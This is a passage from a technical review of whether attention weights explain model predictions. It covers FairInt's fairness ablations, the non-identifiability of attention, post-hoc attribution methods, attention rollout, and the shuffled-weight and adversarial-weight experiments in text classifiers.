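Without penalties, the model was less fair than the plain network, whose gaps were 0.1864 and 0.1013. It was also less fair on the other three datasets, where the equalized odds gap rose by 48 to 79 per cent. (The paper's text gives the increase on Bank Marketing as 37 per cent, but its tables show a 79 per cent increase, from 0.0545 to 0.0973.) Chang and colleagues conclude that the layer detects the biased interactions and embeds them in the representation.

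A simpler explanation is that the layer builds the representation around an estimate of gender. The estimate is the query, and its embedding also enters directly through the residual term. A classifier that works from this representation will probably rely on gender more than a plain network does, even if every attention weight is equal. Training the same layer with all its attention weights fixed at 1/13, since Adult has 13 features besides gender, could separate the two explanations. If the parity gap stayed near 0.1928, the learned weights would have added little to it.

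The ablation also shows that most of FairInt's loss of accuracy on Adult comes from the attention layer. AUC dropped from 0.9097 to 0.8885 before Chang and colleagues added any penalty, which is nearly four fifths of the total loss. The attention layer also made the classifier less fair, but the penalties more than made up for that.

Chang and colleagues also plotted the weights in these four versions. In the fairer versions, each weight varied less from person to person, and the mean weight on relationship was lower. They suggest that future work could limit the variance of the weights as a fairness constraint. But a constant weight can still pass on a proxy for gender (a feature from which a model can infer it). If relationship had a weight of 0.9 for everyone, the variance would be zero, but the attention output would consist mostly of information about who is a husband and who is a wife.

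The penalties could also lower the variance as a side effect. IFC makes the representations of people the reconstructor classes as men more similar to those of people it classes as women. One way to do this is to make their queries more similar, which makes their attention weights more similar too. The comparison covers four versions of one model on one dataset, and the penalties changed both the weights and the gaps, so it cannot show that the change in the weights made the predictions fairer.

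A direct test would be to remove one high-scoring pair and check whether the gaps shrink more than they do after removing a low-scoring pair. *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions* sets the attention weights of individual features to zero for a similar purpose. Chang and colleagues did not remove any single interaction, so their experiments do not show whether the scores rank interactions by their contribution to bias.

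The ablation supports FairInt as a way to reduce bias. Using both penalties gave the smallest gaps on all four datasets, though IFC alone tied on equalized odds for Bank Marketing. The method also needs no hand-picked list of related features and no sensitive attribute at prediction time, so an organisation could have good reasons to use FairInt even if it ignored the attention scores. Because FairInt has only one attention layer, its keys refer to actual features, unlike those in AutoInt's deeper layers.

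### What the scores leave out

The scores for each person must sum to 1, so FairInt's scores cannot show that no interaction is biased. Even if nothing in a dataset were related to gender, the weights on 13 features would still average 0.077. The constraint also complicates comparisons between versions of the model, because when the mean weight on the relationship feature falls, the mean weights on the other features must rise by the same total amount. If the lower weight implies that relationship is less relevant to gender in the fairer model, the higher weights imply that some other features are more relevant.

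The scores also depend on the reconstructor's accuracy. Chang and colleagues report that it predicted gender correctly for 87 per cent of people in Adult and race for 94 per cent of students in Law School. Le Quy and colleagues report that 66.9 per cent of people in Adult are men and 84 per cent of students in Law School are white, so always guessing the larger group would achieve those accuracies. The reconstructor makes about 60 per cent fewer errors than such guessing would, but its accuracy for the smaller group could be much lower than its overall accuracy. If all the errors on Law School concerned non-white students, it would misclassify more than a third of them. Both penalties compare the predicted groups, so these errors would also obscure the differences that FairInt is supposed to reduce.

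Even a perfect reconstructor would make the scores harder to interpret. On Adult, the estimate of gender probably comes largely from the relationship feature, because the labels Husband and Wife almost determine gender. A high score between the estimate and relationship may then link relationship to a processed copy of itself.

Strictly speaking, the finished model has no interactions with gender. It never receives the true gender, so changing it while holding everything else fixed leaves the prediction unchanged, and the mixed difference is zero on every scale. Any interactions in the model are among the other features, including those the reconstructor used to estimate gender. A high score between the estimate and occupation could reflect an interaction between relationship and occupation, but the chart would show only occupation.

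FairInt doesn't score pairs of non-sensitive features, although such pairs can act together as proxies for a sensitive attribute. *How Biased are Your Features?* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2022) gives an example in which a decision tree approves people for health insurance based on their fitness and income. Fit applicants need an income of at least 0.29 on the tree's scale and less fit applicants need at least 0.69, so the effect of income depends on fitness. The tree doesn't use age, but fitness and income both depend on it. The tree approves 69.5 per cent of young people and 16.5 per cent of elderly people, a parity gap of 0.53.

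Ghosh and colleagues split this gap into contributions from single features and from combinations by comparing how much of the variation in the predictions each one accounts for in the two age groups. Fitness alone contributes 0.355, income alone 0.098, and the combination 0.055, which add up to close to the total gap. FairInt would estimate age from fitness and income and report one weight for each, but no number for the combination, which accounts for about a tenth of the gap.

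They then lowered the income threshold for less fit applicants from 0.69 to 0.55, which reduced the parity gap to 0.001. Income's contribution became −0.388, which offset 0.322 from fitness and 0.070 from the combination, slightly more than the combination had contributed before. Because contributions in opposite directions can cancel, a small overall gap is poor evidence that a method has removed the biased interactions from a model.

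### Later tests of attention and bias

Chang and colleagues' proposal to make the weights less variable raises the question of whether similar attention leads to fair predictions. Dong and Quan (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness*. They penalised a model whenever switching the sensitive feature's value, for example from male to female, changed the attention weights on that feature. They applied the penalty to FT-Transformer, a standard attention model for tabular data, and to a simpler model of their own, FCorrTransformer.

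To measure the result, they switched the value of the sensitive feature in the data, left everything else as it was, and recorded how far the distribution of predictions moved. A model with a counterfactual gap of zero gives the same predictions either way. On the Adult test data, they found:

| Model | AUC | Counterfactual gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 0.9011 | 0.1362 | 0.1914 |
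| FT-Transformer with attention penalty | 0.8995 | 0.1150 | 0.2017 |
| FCorrTransformer | 0.9128 | 0.1013 | 0.1766 |
| FCorrTransformer with attention penalty | 0.8994 | 0.0001 | 0.1901 |

The penalty removed only about a sixth of FT-Transformer's counterfactual gap. FT-Transformer has a value projection separate from the query and key, so it can mix in different vectors for different groups even when the attention weights are identical. It also has a residual connection that carries the sensitive feature past the attention step. FCorrTransformer has neither, and it uses the same number for each feature as query, key and value, so making the weights equal also forces the mixed-in values to be nearly equal. When Dong and Quan put the residual connection back in an experiment on bank fraud data, accuracy improved but the penalty lost most of its effect.

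FairInt has a separate value matrix and a residual term, so equal attention weights for men and women would not guarantee equal predictions. Limiting the variance of the weights would therefore probably not be enough to make the model fair.

On Adult, the parity gap rose with the penalty, even in FCorrTransformer, where switching the sensitive feature no longer had any real effect. On the bank fraud data and a set of insurance policies, it fell but did not disappear. A model that does not use the sensitive feature can still treat groups differently through other features that correlate with it. FairInt's classifier never receives the true gender, so its remaining parity gap of 0.1586 on Adult must come entirely from other features.

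Other recent work looks for bias in whole attention heads and then changes them. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) examines a model that matches images with text. Removing four identified heads, or 1 per cent of the total, lowered a measure of gender bias by only about 5 per cent, from 0.381 to 0.362. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers made no comparable difference. FairInt lacks this kind of random control. Removing one of the identified heads also slightly increased age bias for pictures of guards.

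*Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) applies a similar approach to language models. Its method, ROBIN, compares texts that differ only in gender and ranks attention heads by how sensitive they are to the change. It then removes the directions associated with gender from the highest-ranked heads. Both methods rely on a head's response or effect rather than on the size of a weight between two features. They can locate a part of the network that carries bias, but they don't identify which combination of features causes it.

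Researchers can also look for sources of bias without using attention. Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, trained 2,000 random forests on Adult, each on a random fifth of the people and a fifth of the 96 columns. For each column, they compared the average bias of the models trained without it with the average over all models. Leaving out "Relationship: Husband" reduced bias the most. This supports Chang and colleagues' focus on relationship, but it doesn't show that relationship interacts with any other feature. Little and colleagues leave interactions to future work.

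*HIFI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the Harsanyi interaction from game theory, which for two features is the mixed difference, to describe the sensitive information behind several fairness metrics and to reduce bias during training. In tests on five datasets, it improved fairness more than the leading methods that also work during training, with a better trade-off against predictive performance. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Measuring and Explaining Metric Compatibility* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues) breaks fairness metrics down into interactions. In tests on six datasets and seven models, conflicts between fairness and predictive performance came from a small number of interactions, each involving few features. If biased interactions are similarly few, an analyst could test the likely pairs directly. Those tests could show that none of the pairs interact, which FairInt's scores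 cannot.

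## What the arithmetic of attention does and does not guarantee

Take a model with two features, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. Feature 1 is the query and attends to itself and to feature 2. Suppose both weights are always 0.5, and the next layer doubles the mixture, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. The output is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. The mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

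Now suppose the weights are always 0.1 on feature 1 and 0.9 on feature 2, and the model outputs the mixture unchanged. The output is 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂, and the mixed difference is 1 − 0.1 − 0.9 + 0 = 0. Ranking pairs by attention weight would put this pair first, even though only the features in the other model interact.

### Where interactions come from

In the model with equal weights, the interaction comes from the ReLU after the attention step. Song and colleagues say AutoInt's ReLU ensures that its combinations are non-additive. A ReLU makes this possible but doesn't ensure it, because it changes nothing if its input is positive for every combination of values.

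Attention can also create an interaction without any later non-linearity, because a weight can depend on both features. Suppose the weight from feature 1 to feature 2 is 0.9 when both are present and 0.5 otherwise. If feature 1's own value is zero, feature 2's value is x₂ and the model outputs the mixture, the four outputs are:

| | Feature 2 absent | Feature 2 present |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 absent | 0 | 0.5 |
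| Feature 1 present | 0 | 0.9 |

The mixed difference is 0.4, which is how much the weight rises when feature 1 appears. A weight fixed at 0.9 would give no interaction. Averaging the weight hides whether it varies. If the four combinations are equally common, the mean weight is 0.6, the same as in a model whose weight is always 0.6 and whose features don't interact. Song and colleagues' dataset-wide heat map and Chang and colleagues' mean weights are averages of this kind.

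Because the weights sum to 1, two features can also interact when neither is the query. Suppose a fixed query attends to features 2 and 3, and feature 2 has a value of zero but a key that attracts weight. When feature 2 appears, the weight on feature 3 drops from 0.5 to 0.25. If feature 3's value is x₃, the output is 0.25 with both features, 0.5 with feature 3 alone and 0 otherwise, so the mixed difference is −0.25. FairInt's layer could make relationship and education interact in this way.

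### Short value vectors and the residual path

A feature's contribution to an attention layer is its weight multiplied by its value vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of this product in BERT, a language model with 144 attention heads, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. In the head where the lengths of the value vectors varied most relative to their mean, those lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so the contributions of two words with equal weights could differ thirteenfold in size.

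Earlier researchers had noticed that many of BERT's attention heads gave very large weights to the marker that separates paragraphs in its input. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's vectors were shortest where its weights were largest, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so the marker added little to the heads' output. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. The weights were therefore most misleading for the marker. Common words also tended to have shorter vectors, which reduced their contribution. Vector length had a rank correlation of 0.75 with a word's rarity, compared with 0.06 for the weight.

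The same thing can happen with tabular data. In AutoInt, a numerical feature whose value is zero has an embedding of zero. Its key is therefore also zero, so its score with every query is 0. If the other 38 features in a Criteo ad record had scores of −2, the zero feature would get a weight of 0.16 and each of the others 0.02. The zero feature would have the largest weight in the row but add nothing to the mixture, although it would reduce what the others add.

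Length is only a partial correction because it doesn't show whether later layers use the vector. A long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect those layers, or two long vectors may cancel each other out.

The residual path limits the influence of the weights in another way. In the worked example where gender attended mostly to relationship, the value vectors held only zeros and ones, and the mixture was (0.33, 0.91). If the residual connection adds (−2, 4) before the ReLU, the result is (0, 4.91). With any weights, the first number would be 0 and the second would be between 4 and 5. A heat map would show most of the weight on relationship, but moving all the weight elsewhere would barely change the output.

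### Different weights, same output

Attention weights can sometimes change without affecting the output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved this in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), using the number of features and the dimension of the value vectors.

Suppose one query gives weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$ to *n* features with value vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$. Adding a change $\delta_k$ to each weight leaves the mixture the same, and keeps the sum of the weights at 1, if

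$$\sum_k \delta_k v_k = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_k \delta_k = 0.$$

If the value vectors span at most *r* dimensions, the first condition amounts to at most *r* independent equations. The second adds one more. The *n* weights can therefore move in at least *n* − *r* − 1 independent directions. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps every weight positive. The later layers receive the same vector as before, so the prediction does not change.

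For example, suppose three features have one-dimensional values of 0, 1 and 2, and weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The mixture is 0.15. Weights of 0.86, 0.13 and 0.01 also give 0.15, although the second feature now appears 13 times as important as the third.

AutoInt's embeddings have 16 dimensions. Its first layer projects them to 32, but a linear projection can't increase the number of dimensions they span. FairInt's embeddings have only four. The formula gives these minimum numbers of free directions for each query and head:

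| Model and dataset | Features attended to | Dimensions, at most | Free directions, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInt, MovieLens-1M | 7 | 16 | 0 |
| AutoInt, KDD12 | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| AutoInt, Avazu | 23 | 16 | 6 |
| AutoInt, Criteo | 39 | 16 | 22 |
| FairInt, Law School | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| FairInt, Adult | 13 | 4 | 8 |
| FairInt, Bank Marketing | 15 | 4 | 10 |
| FairInt, Diabetes | 48 | 4 | 43 |

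(The FairInt rows assume that the published attribute counts include the label and the sensitive attribute, as they do for Adult.) The objection therefore applies to the weights that Chang and colleagues plotted for Adult, but it does not apply to Song and colleagues' MovieLens heat maps unless the value vectors are linearly dependent.

Brunner and colleagues suggested subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the mixture. They called the remainder "effective attention", which can include negative numbers. In BERT, whose heads have 64 dimensions, effective attention matched the raw weights for texts of up to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and diverged from them as texts got longer. The large weights on the separating marker in the middle layers disappeared, which fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that the marker adds little to the mixture.

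But alternative weights give the same output only for the given input. If the third feature's value changes from 2 to 4 and the weights stay fixed, the mixture rises from 0.15 to 0.25 with the original weights but only to 0.17 with the alternative ones. So the actual weights still affect how the layer responds to a change in its input.

### Which alternatives a trained model can produce

The proof treats the weights as freely chosen numbers, but a model has to compute them from queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that this rules out many of the alternatives. With keys of length 64, a head's table of scores has rank at most 64, meaning at most 64 of its rows are linearly independent.

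Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the point on film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they randomly generated 1,000 alternative sets of weights that left the head's output unchanged. All of them required a table of scores with full rank, which the head couldn't produce. Random sampling could miss special alternatives with a lower rank, and they still concluded that weights can be non-unique. Shorter keys leave less room for alternatives, and they didn't hurt accuracy in this test, which was 88.8 per cent with keys of length 2 and 80.3 per cent with keys of length 64.

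The softmax supports a stronger conclusion for AutoInt's first layer, where two different sets of weights that the layer can compute can't have the same weighted mean embedding. The keys and values there are projections of the same embeddings, so feature *k*'s score is $\langle u, e_k\rangle$ for some vector *u* that depends on the query. If different query and key matrices moved *u* steadily in a direction *d*, the weighted mean of the embeddings would move along *d* at a rate equal to the variance of $\langle d, e_k\rangle$ under the weights. That variance is positive unless all the scores change by the same amount, which leaves the weights unchanged. The head output is the value matrix applied to the weighted mean, so it also differs as long as that matrix preserves all 16 dimensions.

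In the example with values 0, 1 and 2, suppose the scores also come from those three numbers. Infinitely many sets of weights give a mixture of 0.15, but the softmax can produce only one of them, about 0.866, 0.118 and 0.016. Similarly, the weights in AutoInt's first layer on Criteo have at least 22 free directions, but no choice of queries and keys could move the weights along them while the embeddings stayed the same. The same holds for FairInt if its value matrix preserves all four dimensions.

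This reply has limits. It doesn't cover AutoInt's second and third layers, because they compress vectors of 64 numbers into values of 32. Retraining the model could produce different embeddings. The ReLU can also erase differences between head outputs, as it did with the first number in the residual example. Even if a weight is unique, it may not have much influence on the model's output.

### Attention compared with gradients and word removal

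In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) derived formulas to compare attention with two kinds of post-hoc explanation, which analysts compute after training. Gradient methods measure how the output responds to a small change in a word's embedding. LIME removes random sets of words, records the outputs and fits a linear model to them.

Their classifier has one attention layer and a linear output. With a single head, the gradient for word *t* is

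$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\Big[\,W_V^\top w + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,\big\langle w,\; v_t - \textstyle\sum_s \alpha_s v_s\big\rangle\, W_K^\top q\,\Big]$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the word's weight, *w* contains the output layer's coefficients, *q* is the query and *d* is the length of the keys. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the word's value vector. The second is the effect of changing how much weight the word gets. The attention weight multiplies both, which explains why gradients and weights often correlate in simple models. But the brackets determine the sign, and they can be close to zero.

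Lopardo and colleagues show that, for long documents, LIME's score is roughly proportional to $\langle w, \alpha_t v_t\rangle$ minus the same quantity for the placeholder that replaces a removed word. LIME therefore accounts for the output layer, which the attention weight alone does not. In their example review, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, but none of the other methods did. All of them gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and one of the gradient methods showed that it counted against a positive verdict.

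They conclude that post-hoc methods offer more insight than attention weights. The formulas support this for the sign and the effect of the output layer. But a word can still have influence when the output layer cancels its value vector, although they treat it as having none. Suppose feature A has a weight of 0.9 and contributes nothing, while feature B has a weight of 0.1 and contributes 2 per unit of weight. The output is 0.2. Without A, B would have a weight of 1 and the output would be 2, so A has a large influence because it reduces B's weight. The LIME formula misses this because it assumes a long document in which every weight is tiny. In a table with 7 or 13 features, the weights can't all be tiny. The second term of the exact gradient formula includes the effect.

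Neither kind of post-hoc score detects interactions. Fitting an unweighted linear model to the four outputs of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives the same coefficients, 0.5 and 0.5, as fitting one to the additive function 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, although the mixed difference is 1 for the first function and 0 for the second.

Post-hoc scores also depend on choices that a heat map doesn't show, such as the baseline and the method of removing a feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six such methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Lopardo and colleagues' formulas cover only a single layer with no ReLU or residual connection, so they don't apply to AutoInt or FairInt.

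### The case for "efficient" attention

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, defend attention against the formal objections. They accept that many sets of weights can give the same output, but argue that one part of the weights, which they call efficient attention, is unique and causally relevant. They obtain it by removing every component that affects neither the mixture nor the sum of the weights. Brunner and colleagues had considered this version and set it aside because they found its interpretation unclear.

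Efficient attention is unique, meaning that any two sets of weights that give the same mixture have the same efficient part. But it can contain negative weights, so it is not always a probability distribution, although Naim and Asher claim to prove that it is. In the example with values 0, 1 and 2 and weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the only direction that preserves both the mixture and the sum is (1, −2, 1). Removing the component in that direction leaves 0.758, 0.333 and −0.092. These numbers still sum to 1 and give the same mixture of 0.15, but one of them is negative. The proof works for two features, but extending it one feature at a time fails because that step applies the result to the first *n* of *n* + 1 weights, which need not sum to 1.

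They also ran three experiments on film reviews and news texts:

- Replacing the raw weights with the efficient ones barely changed the predictions. The algebra guarantees this, so the experiment mainly checks the software.
- They compared the original weights with alternatives trained to give similar predictions, and described the differences between the efficient parts as negligible. On another distance measure in their appendix, the differences ranged from 0.15 to 0.70. The theory doesn't require the efficient parts to match here, because two different mixtures can lead to the same prediction.
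- They replaced each weight *a* with 1 − *a*, which changed the predictions noticeably. But for *n* words the new weights sum to *n* − 1, so in a text of 200 words the total goes from 1 to 199. The change in the prediction could come from this increase in scale and need not reflect which words had the most weight.

The efficient part can also misstate the effect of changing an input. Suppose relationship and marital status have identical value vectors for some person, with weights of 0.60 and 0.05. Efficient attention assigns 0.325 to each. If relationship's value vector then changes while the weights stay fixed, the mixture moves by 0.60 times the change, which matches the raw weight and not the efficient one.

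### Combining heads and layers

To get one number per pair of features, analysts have to combine weights from several heads and layers, and the method they choose can change the ranking. Suppose one head gives features A and B weights of 0.6 and 0.4, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.5, with the rest going to C. Averaging ranks B above A (0.45 against 0.35), but taking the maximum ranks A above B (0.6 against 0.5). Neither method accounts for the value vectors, so two heads that push the prediction in opposite directions look the same as two that reinforce each other.

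*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes a version that averages the heads in each layer, gives half the total weight to the residual connection, and multiplies the resulting attention matrices together across layers.

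Suppose that in each of two layers, gender has a weight of 0.6 on relationship and 0.4 on itself, and relationship has a weight of 0.2 on gender and 0.8 on itself. If half of each feature's total weight is assigned to the residual connection, gender's weights become 0.3 on relationship and 0.7 on itself, and relationship's become 0.1 on gender and 0.9 on itself. The total weight from relationship to gender over two layers is then 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.48. Without the residual correction it would be 0.72. The equal split is an assumption, and AutoInt's residual connection has its own learned matrix, so its real share could be almost anything.

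Rollout accounts for the mixing of features in earlier layers, which a single layer's heat map leaves out. Brunner and colleagues found that this mixing is strong in BERT, though a word usually remained the largest single contributor to its own vector. But rollout omits the value vectors and the ReLU, and its result is the same whichever class the model predicts. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which applies the method to the features of a regression model, therefore uses words such as "influence" only for the flow that rollout describes, not for what happens to the model's internal vectors. Rollout also cannot represent an interaction for a given case, because multiplying fixed tables of weights describes a purely additive calculation.

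### Explaining why a head attends

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain where attention scores come from in a language model. Attention weights are computed from these scores. Their method, developed at Anthropic, first uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an internal vector as a sum of a few learned patterns. They call these patterns features, but they mean concepts like "name of an aunt or uncle" rather than columns in a table.

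When the query and key vectors are each written as a sum of patterns, their inner product expands into one term for each pair of patterns, plus terms for a bias and for whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. The largest terms show which pairs made the score high. Franco and Crovella (2025) also trace attention to signals that the model writes into one token and reads from another in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*.

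In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a sentence about Aunt Sally, then a second sentence that breaks off after "Aunt", and correctly continues with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues found that the scores of the relevant heads came partly from a general pattern for names and partly from a pattern for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the aunt-and-uncle pattern from the key side of 3 to 10 per cent of the heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. When they also froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get this effect, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

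The breakdown of the score does not show what the head then does with the information. To measure this, Kamath and colleagues compute "head loadings", which multiply the attention weight by how strongly the head's value and output matrices connect a source pattern to a target pattern. A head with a large weight but a negligible connection gets a negligible loading. They also test their explanations by intervening on the model. It answered yes when asked whether a banana is yellow, but no when they replaced "yellow" with "red" in the queries of a few heads.

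The method explains each attention score separately, so finding out why a competing position received less weight after the softmax still takes manual inspection. A head's role in one prompt also may not generalise. The Transformer Circuits Thread, introducing a visualisation tool called HeadVis, notes that heads can behave quite differently on broad data than on a specific dataset.

This kind of breakdown would add little in AutoInt's first layer, because each score there comes from only two columns of the table. It could help more in the second layer, where each vector mixes several columns. But because of the ReLU between the layers, these vectors are not simple sums of contributions from the original columns, so an analyst would first have to train an autoencoder or approximate the ReLU with a linear function.

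## Experiments that alter attention weights in text models

A model can give large attention weights to inputs it hardly uses, but finding out how often trained models do this takes experiments. Researchers first measured it in text classifiers by overwriting a trained model's attention weights and recording the effect on its predictions.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models on ten datasets that included film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. Most of the models used a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. The model used a single query to give each vector an attention weight, then made its prediction from the weighted sum. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explained the predictions, they should agree with other measures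 of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

They used two such measures. One was the gradient for each word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other, leave-one-out, deletes the word and records how far the output moves. To compare rankings they used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of words in a text and subtracts the share that two measures rank in opposite orders from the share that they rank in the same order. A tau of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Two of the datasets gave very different results (each range covers the averages for the two classes):

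| | 20 Newsgroups | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tell hockey posts from baseball posts | Tell whether a discharge summary has a diabetes code |
| Average length in words | 115 | 1,858 |
| Tau, weights and gradients, LSTM | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.38 to 0.47 |
| Tau, weights and leave-one-out, LSTM | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.38 to 0.44 |
| Tau, weights and gradients, no LSTM | 0.65 to 0.66 | 0.68 |

The weights and the gradients put only 54 per cent of word pairs in the same order when tau is 0.08, and about 74 per cent when it is 0.47. The models in the last row computed each word's vector from that word alone, and agreement was much higher on both datasets. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM lowers the agreement, because its vector for one word can contain information from all the others. A heat map might therefore highlight "was" when the vector at that position mostly describes "waste".

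Irrelevant words could also lower tau, since their order is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace reply that the gradient and leave-one-out rankings include the same irrelevant words, yet tau between those two rankings was on average 0.2 to 0.25 higher than tau between either one and attention.

In their second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times without changing the word vectors, and took the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the model gave "waste" a large weight and put the probability of a positive verdict at 0.01. Shuffling moved that probability by a median of 0.006. The output also changed little for many other texts, even when one word had most of the weight. But shuffling changed the predictions a lot for summaries that the model classed as diabetic, which they attribute to a few words that almost settle the diagnosis.

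They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. The divergence often came close to the maximum. This is unsurprising given the count of free directions in the previous section. If only one output number has to stay the same, the weights on the 179 words of an average film review can move in at least 177 independent directions.

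### Removing inputs in order of weight

Shuffling changes all the weights at once, so it can't show whether the largest weight marks the most important input. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this by removing inputs from the attention layer. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the layer, not the original words, which is a less demanding test than Jain and Wallace's. Their main model sorted documents into five or ten categories and attended to whole sentences. They set one sentence's weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, and compared the result with that of removing a random sentence.

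In the vast majority of documents, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. In most of the exceptions, the two weights were almost equal. But the changes were often tiny, even when the weights differed by 0.4. In 7.6 to 12.2 per cent of documents, depending on the dataset, removing the top sentence changed the predicted category and removing the random one did not. In 84 to 90 per cent, neither removal changed it. Redundancy probably explains some of this, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that each identify the topic.

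Serrano and Smith then removed inputs one after another until the predicted category changed. An order that ranks inputs well by importance should need few removals. They compared a random order with orders based on attention weight, the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and the product of the two. Ordering by attention weight often beat the random order, but ordering by gradient did better still. They tested 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention layer. In every one, documents where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered documents where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

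The gradient has an advantage over the attention weight because its sign distinguishes evidence for the prediction from evidence against it. Suppose three sentences have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and contribute −1, 2 and 1 per unit of weight to the score for the predicted category, which wins if the total is positive. The score is −0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.3. Removing the sentence with the largest weight, and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1, raises the score to 1.6 because that sentence was evidence against the prediction. Removing the next largest leaves a score of 1, so removing sentences in order of weight does not change the prediction while any sentence remains. The gradient order starts with the sentence that contributes 2 per unit of weight, and removing it lowers the score to −0.43, which changes the prediction.

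The size of the weight still matters, because removing an input with a tiny weight usually does little. Serrano and Smith compared the effects of removing only the top-ranked input under different rankings. In 14 of 24 models, removing the input with the largest gradient changed the predicted category less often than removing the one with the largest attention weight. Removing the input with the largest product of weight and gradient changed it more often than using attention alone in all 24. This product resembles a pair's contribution in AFM, since both combine an input's share of the mixture with what the model does with that input.

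Many predictions stayed the same even after most of the inputs were removed. In networks that attended directly to hundreds of words, the category often changed only after many more words were removed than just those with large weights. For some combinations of model and ranking, the median document kept its category until all or nearly all of its inputs were removed. Predictions changed sooner when the earlier layers mixed only neighbouring words. They changed much sooner when those layers did no mixing, and in that case attention ranked the inputs about as well as the gradient or better. This matches Jain and Wallace's contrast between models with and without an LSTM.

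### Equal weights and retrained adversaries

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that these models had learned their attention weights together with their other parts, so overwriting the weights breaks the link that made them look explanatory. They also tested whether the models needed attention at all by retraining the classifiers with equal weights on every word and comparing F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes.

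The dataset on which attention agreed least with the other measures therefore hardly requires attention. If a model doesn't need learned weights, the fact that its predictions survive a shuffle is weak evidence about models that do. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both news datasets from their later tests for this reason.

They replaced the text-by-text search for adversarial weights with a complete second model. They trained it to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible:

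$$L = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

Here TVD is the total variation distance between the two models' predictions, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours different weights. Such a model must compute these weights from the text using the same parameters for every review, so the weights can't be chosen separately for each one.

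Wiegreffe and Pinter were able to train such adversaries. On film reviews, one scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, while its attention weights diverged from the original's by an average of 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.69. On Diabetes, one matched the original's score of 0.775 with a divergence of 0.409. The text-by-text search had exaggerated how much the weights could change, but Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate.

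They then tested whether the adversaries' weights were as useful as the originals. A simple network that processed each word separately received a fixed set of weights for every text and learned to classify from the weighted words. Its F1 depended on where the weights came from:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews (SST) | Long film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
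| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped a network that had never seen the LSTM's internal vectors, so they are not arbitrary. The comparison with the adversaries is harder to interpret on Diabetes, because the adversary itself had an F1 of only 0.690. On the long film reviews, the adversary was as accurate as the original model, but its weights still guided the network poorly.

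This is good evidence that learned weights contain information about which words predict the label, but it does not show that the original model relied on those words. The LSTM processed the whole text before computing the attention weights, so the weights may also have passed on some information about its prediction.

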